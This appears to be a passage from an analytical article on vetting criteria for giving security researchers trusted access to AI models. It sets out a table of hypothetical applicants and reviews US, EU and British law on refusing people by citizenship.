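RUSI has called for published criteria for a "trusted" designation. Applicants would then know what to prepare, and outsiders could check whether reviewers followed the rules. An independent body could also accredit researchers, so that several companies could rely on one check. The work looks manageable. If each review took three hours, which is a guess, 10,000 applicants would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 reviewers for a year. By Microsoft's estimate, the same number of export licences would take at least twice as many hours.

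The scheme would treat five imaginary applicants like this:

| Applicant | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| Indian citizen in Leeds with five years of credited findings and no government clients | Help with demonstrations of flaws |
| Self-taught newcomer in Kathmandu | Supervised test environment, then a review |
| Iranian citizen in Germany with a good record and retired parents in Tehran | The same as for the Indian citizen, unless there are signs of pressure |
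| Engineer in Shanghai whose employer must report flaws to the government | No advanced access while that duty applies |
| American freelancer who sells exploits and will not name the buyers | Refusal |

A citizens-only rule would admit the American and exclude the other four. But the scheme would probably admit him too if he had a good record and claimed to have no buyers.

### When refusing people by citizenship is unlawful

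Companies are not entirely free to choose a citizenship rule, even if they think it safer. The law differs for employees and customers.

For employees in the United States, the main provision is section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, which bars employers with more than three staff from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and dismissal. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum, and permanent residents who do not delay applying for citizenship. Engineers on work visas do not have this protection, although other laws forbid discrimination against them based on national origin. An employer may reserve a job for citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, as with posts that need a clearance.

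Export controls do not normally justify a citizens-only job, because permanent residents and people granted asylum are also US persons. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case about its export checks. The department had found that GM required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work, though GM did not need the passport for those checks. An employer can avoid this mistake by first finding out whether a new employee is a US person and checking her nationality only if she is not.

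Section 1324b does not cover customers, but they may be able to use section 1981 of title 42, a civil rights law passed after the Civil War. It gives everyone within the jurisdiction of the United States the same right to make contracts as "white citizens". Courts disagree on whether it stops private businesses from discriminating against foreigners. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce*, a federal appeals court in the South ruled in the 1980s that the law did not protect an Indian citizen whom a bank had refused a credit card. Congress amended the law in 1991 to cover private discrimination expressly, and in 1998 the federal appeals court in New York held in *Anderson v. Conboy* that this included discrimination against non-citizens.

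The federal appeals court for California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, ruled in *Rajaram v. Meta* in 2024 that section 1981 also protects US citizens from employers who prefer foreigners. That decision concerned hiring, but the section covers contracts in general. If an AI company turned away a permanent resident in Texas for lacking citizenship, she would therefore have a serious but uncertain argument. The section probably wouldn't help a researcher in Bengaluru, because she is outside the United States.

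California's Unruh Civil Rights Act more clearly bars businesses from discriminating against customers within the state because of their citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires it. A valid federal order like the one in June could give a company a defence that its own preference for Americans would not.

In the European Union, workers from one member country can generally challenge an employer in another that rejects them because of their nationality. People from outside the EU have less protection, and the EU's directive against racial discrimination does not cover unequal treatment based on nationality. A 2018 regulation on "geo-blocking" bars traders from refusing many online services because of a customer's nationality or place of residence. It covers consumers who live in the EU, whatever their citizenship, so an Iranian in Germany might be able to rely on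 it. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a professional researcher, or a service that vets every user individually.

British law is stricter. The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, in services as well as jobs. It allows exceptions for rules that other legislation requires and for proportionate steps to safeguard national security. If an AI company refused the researcher in Leeds because of her Indian passport, it would probably have to rely on the second exception. The company would find it hard to prove that the refusal was proportionate if it had never looked at her work.
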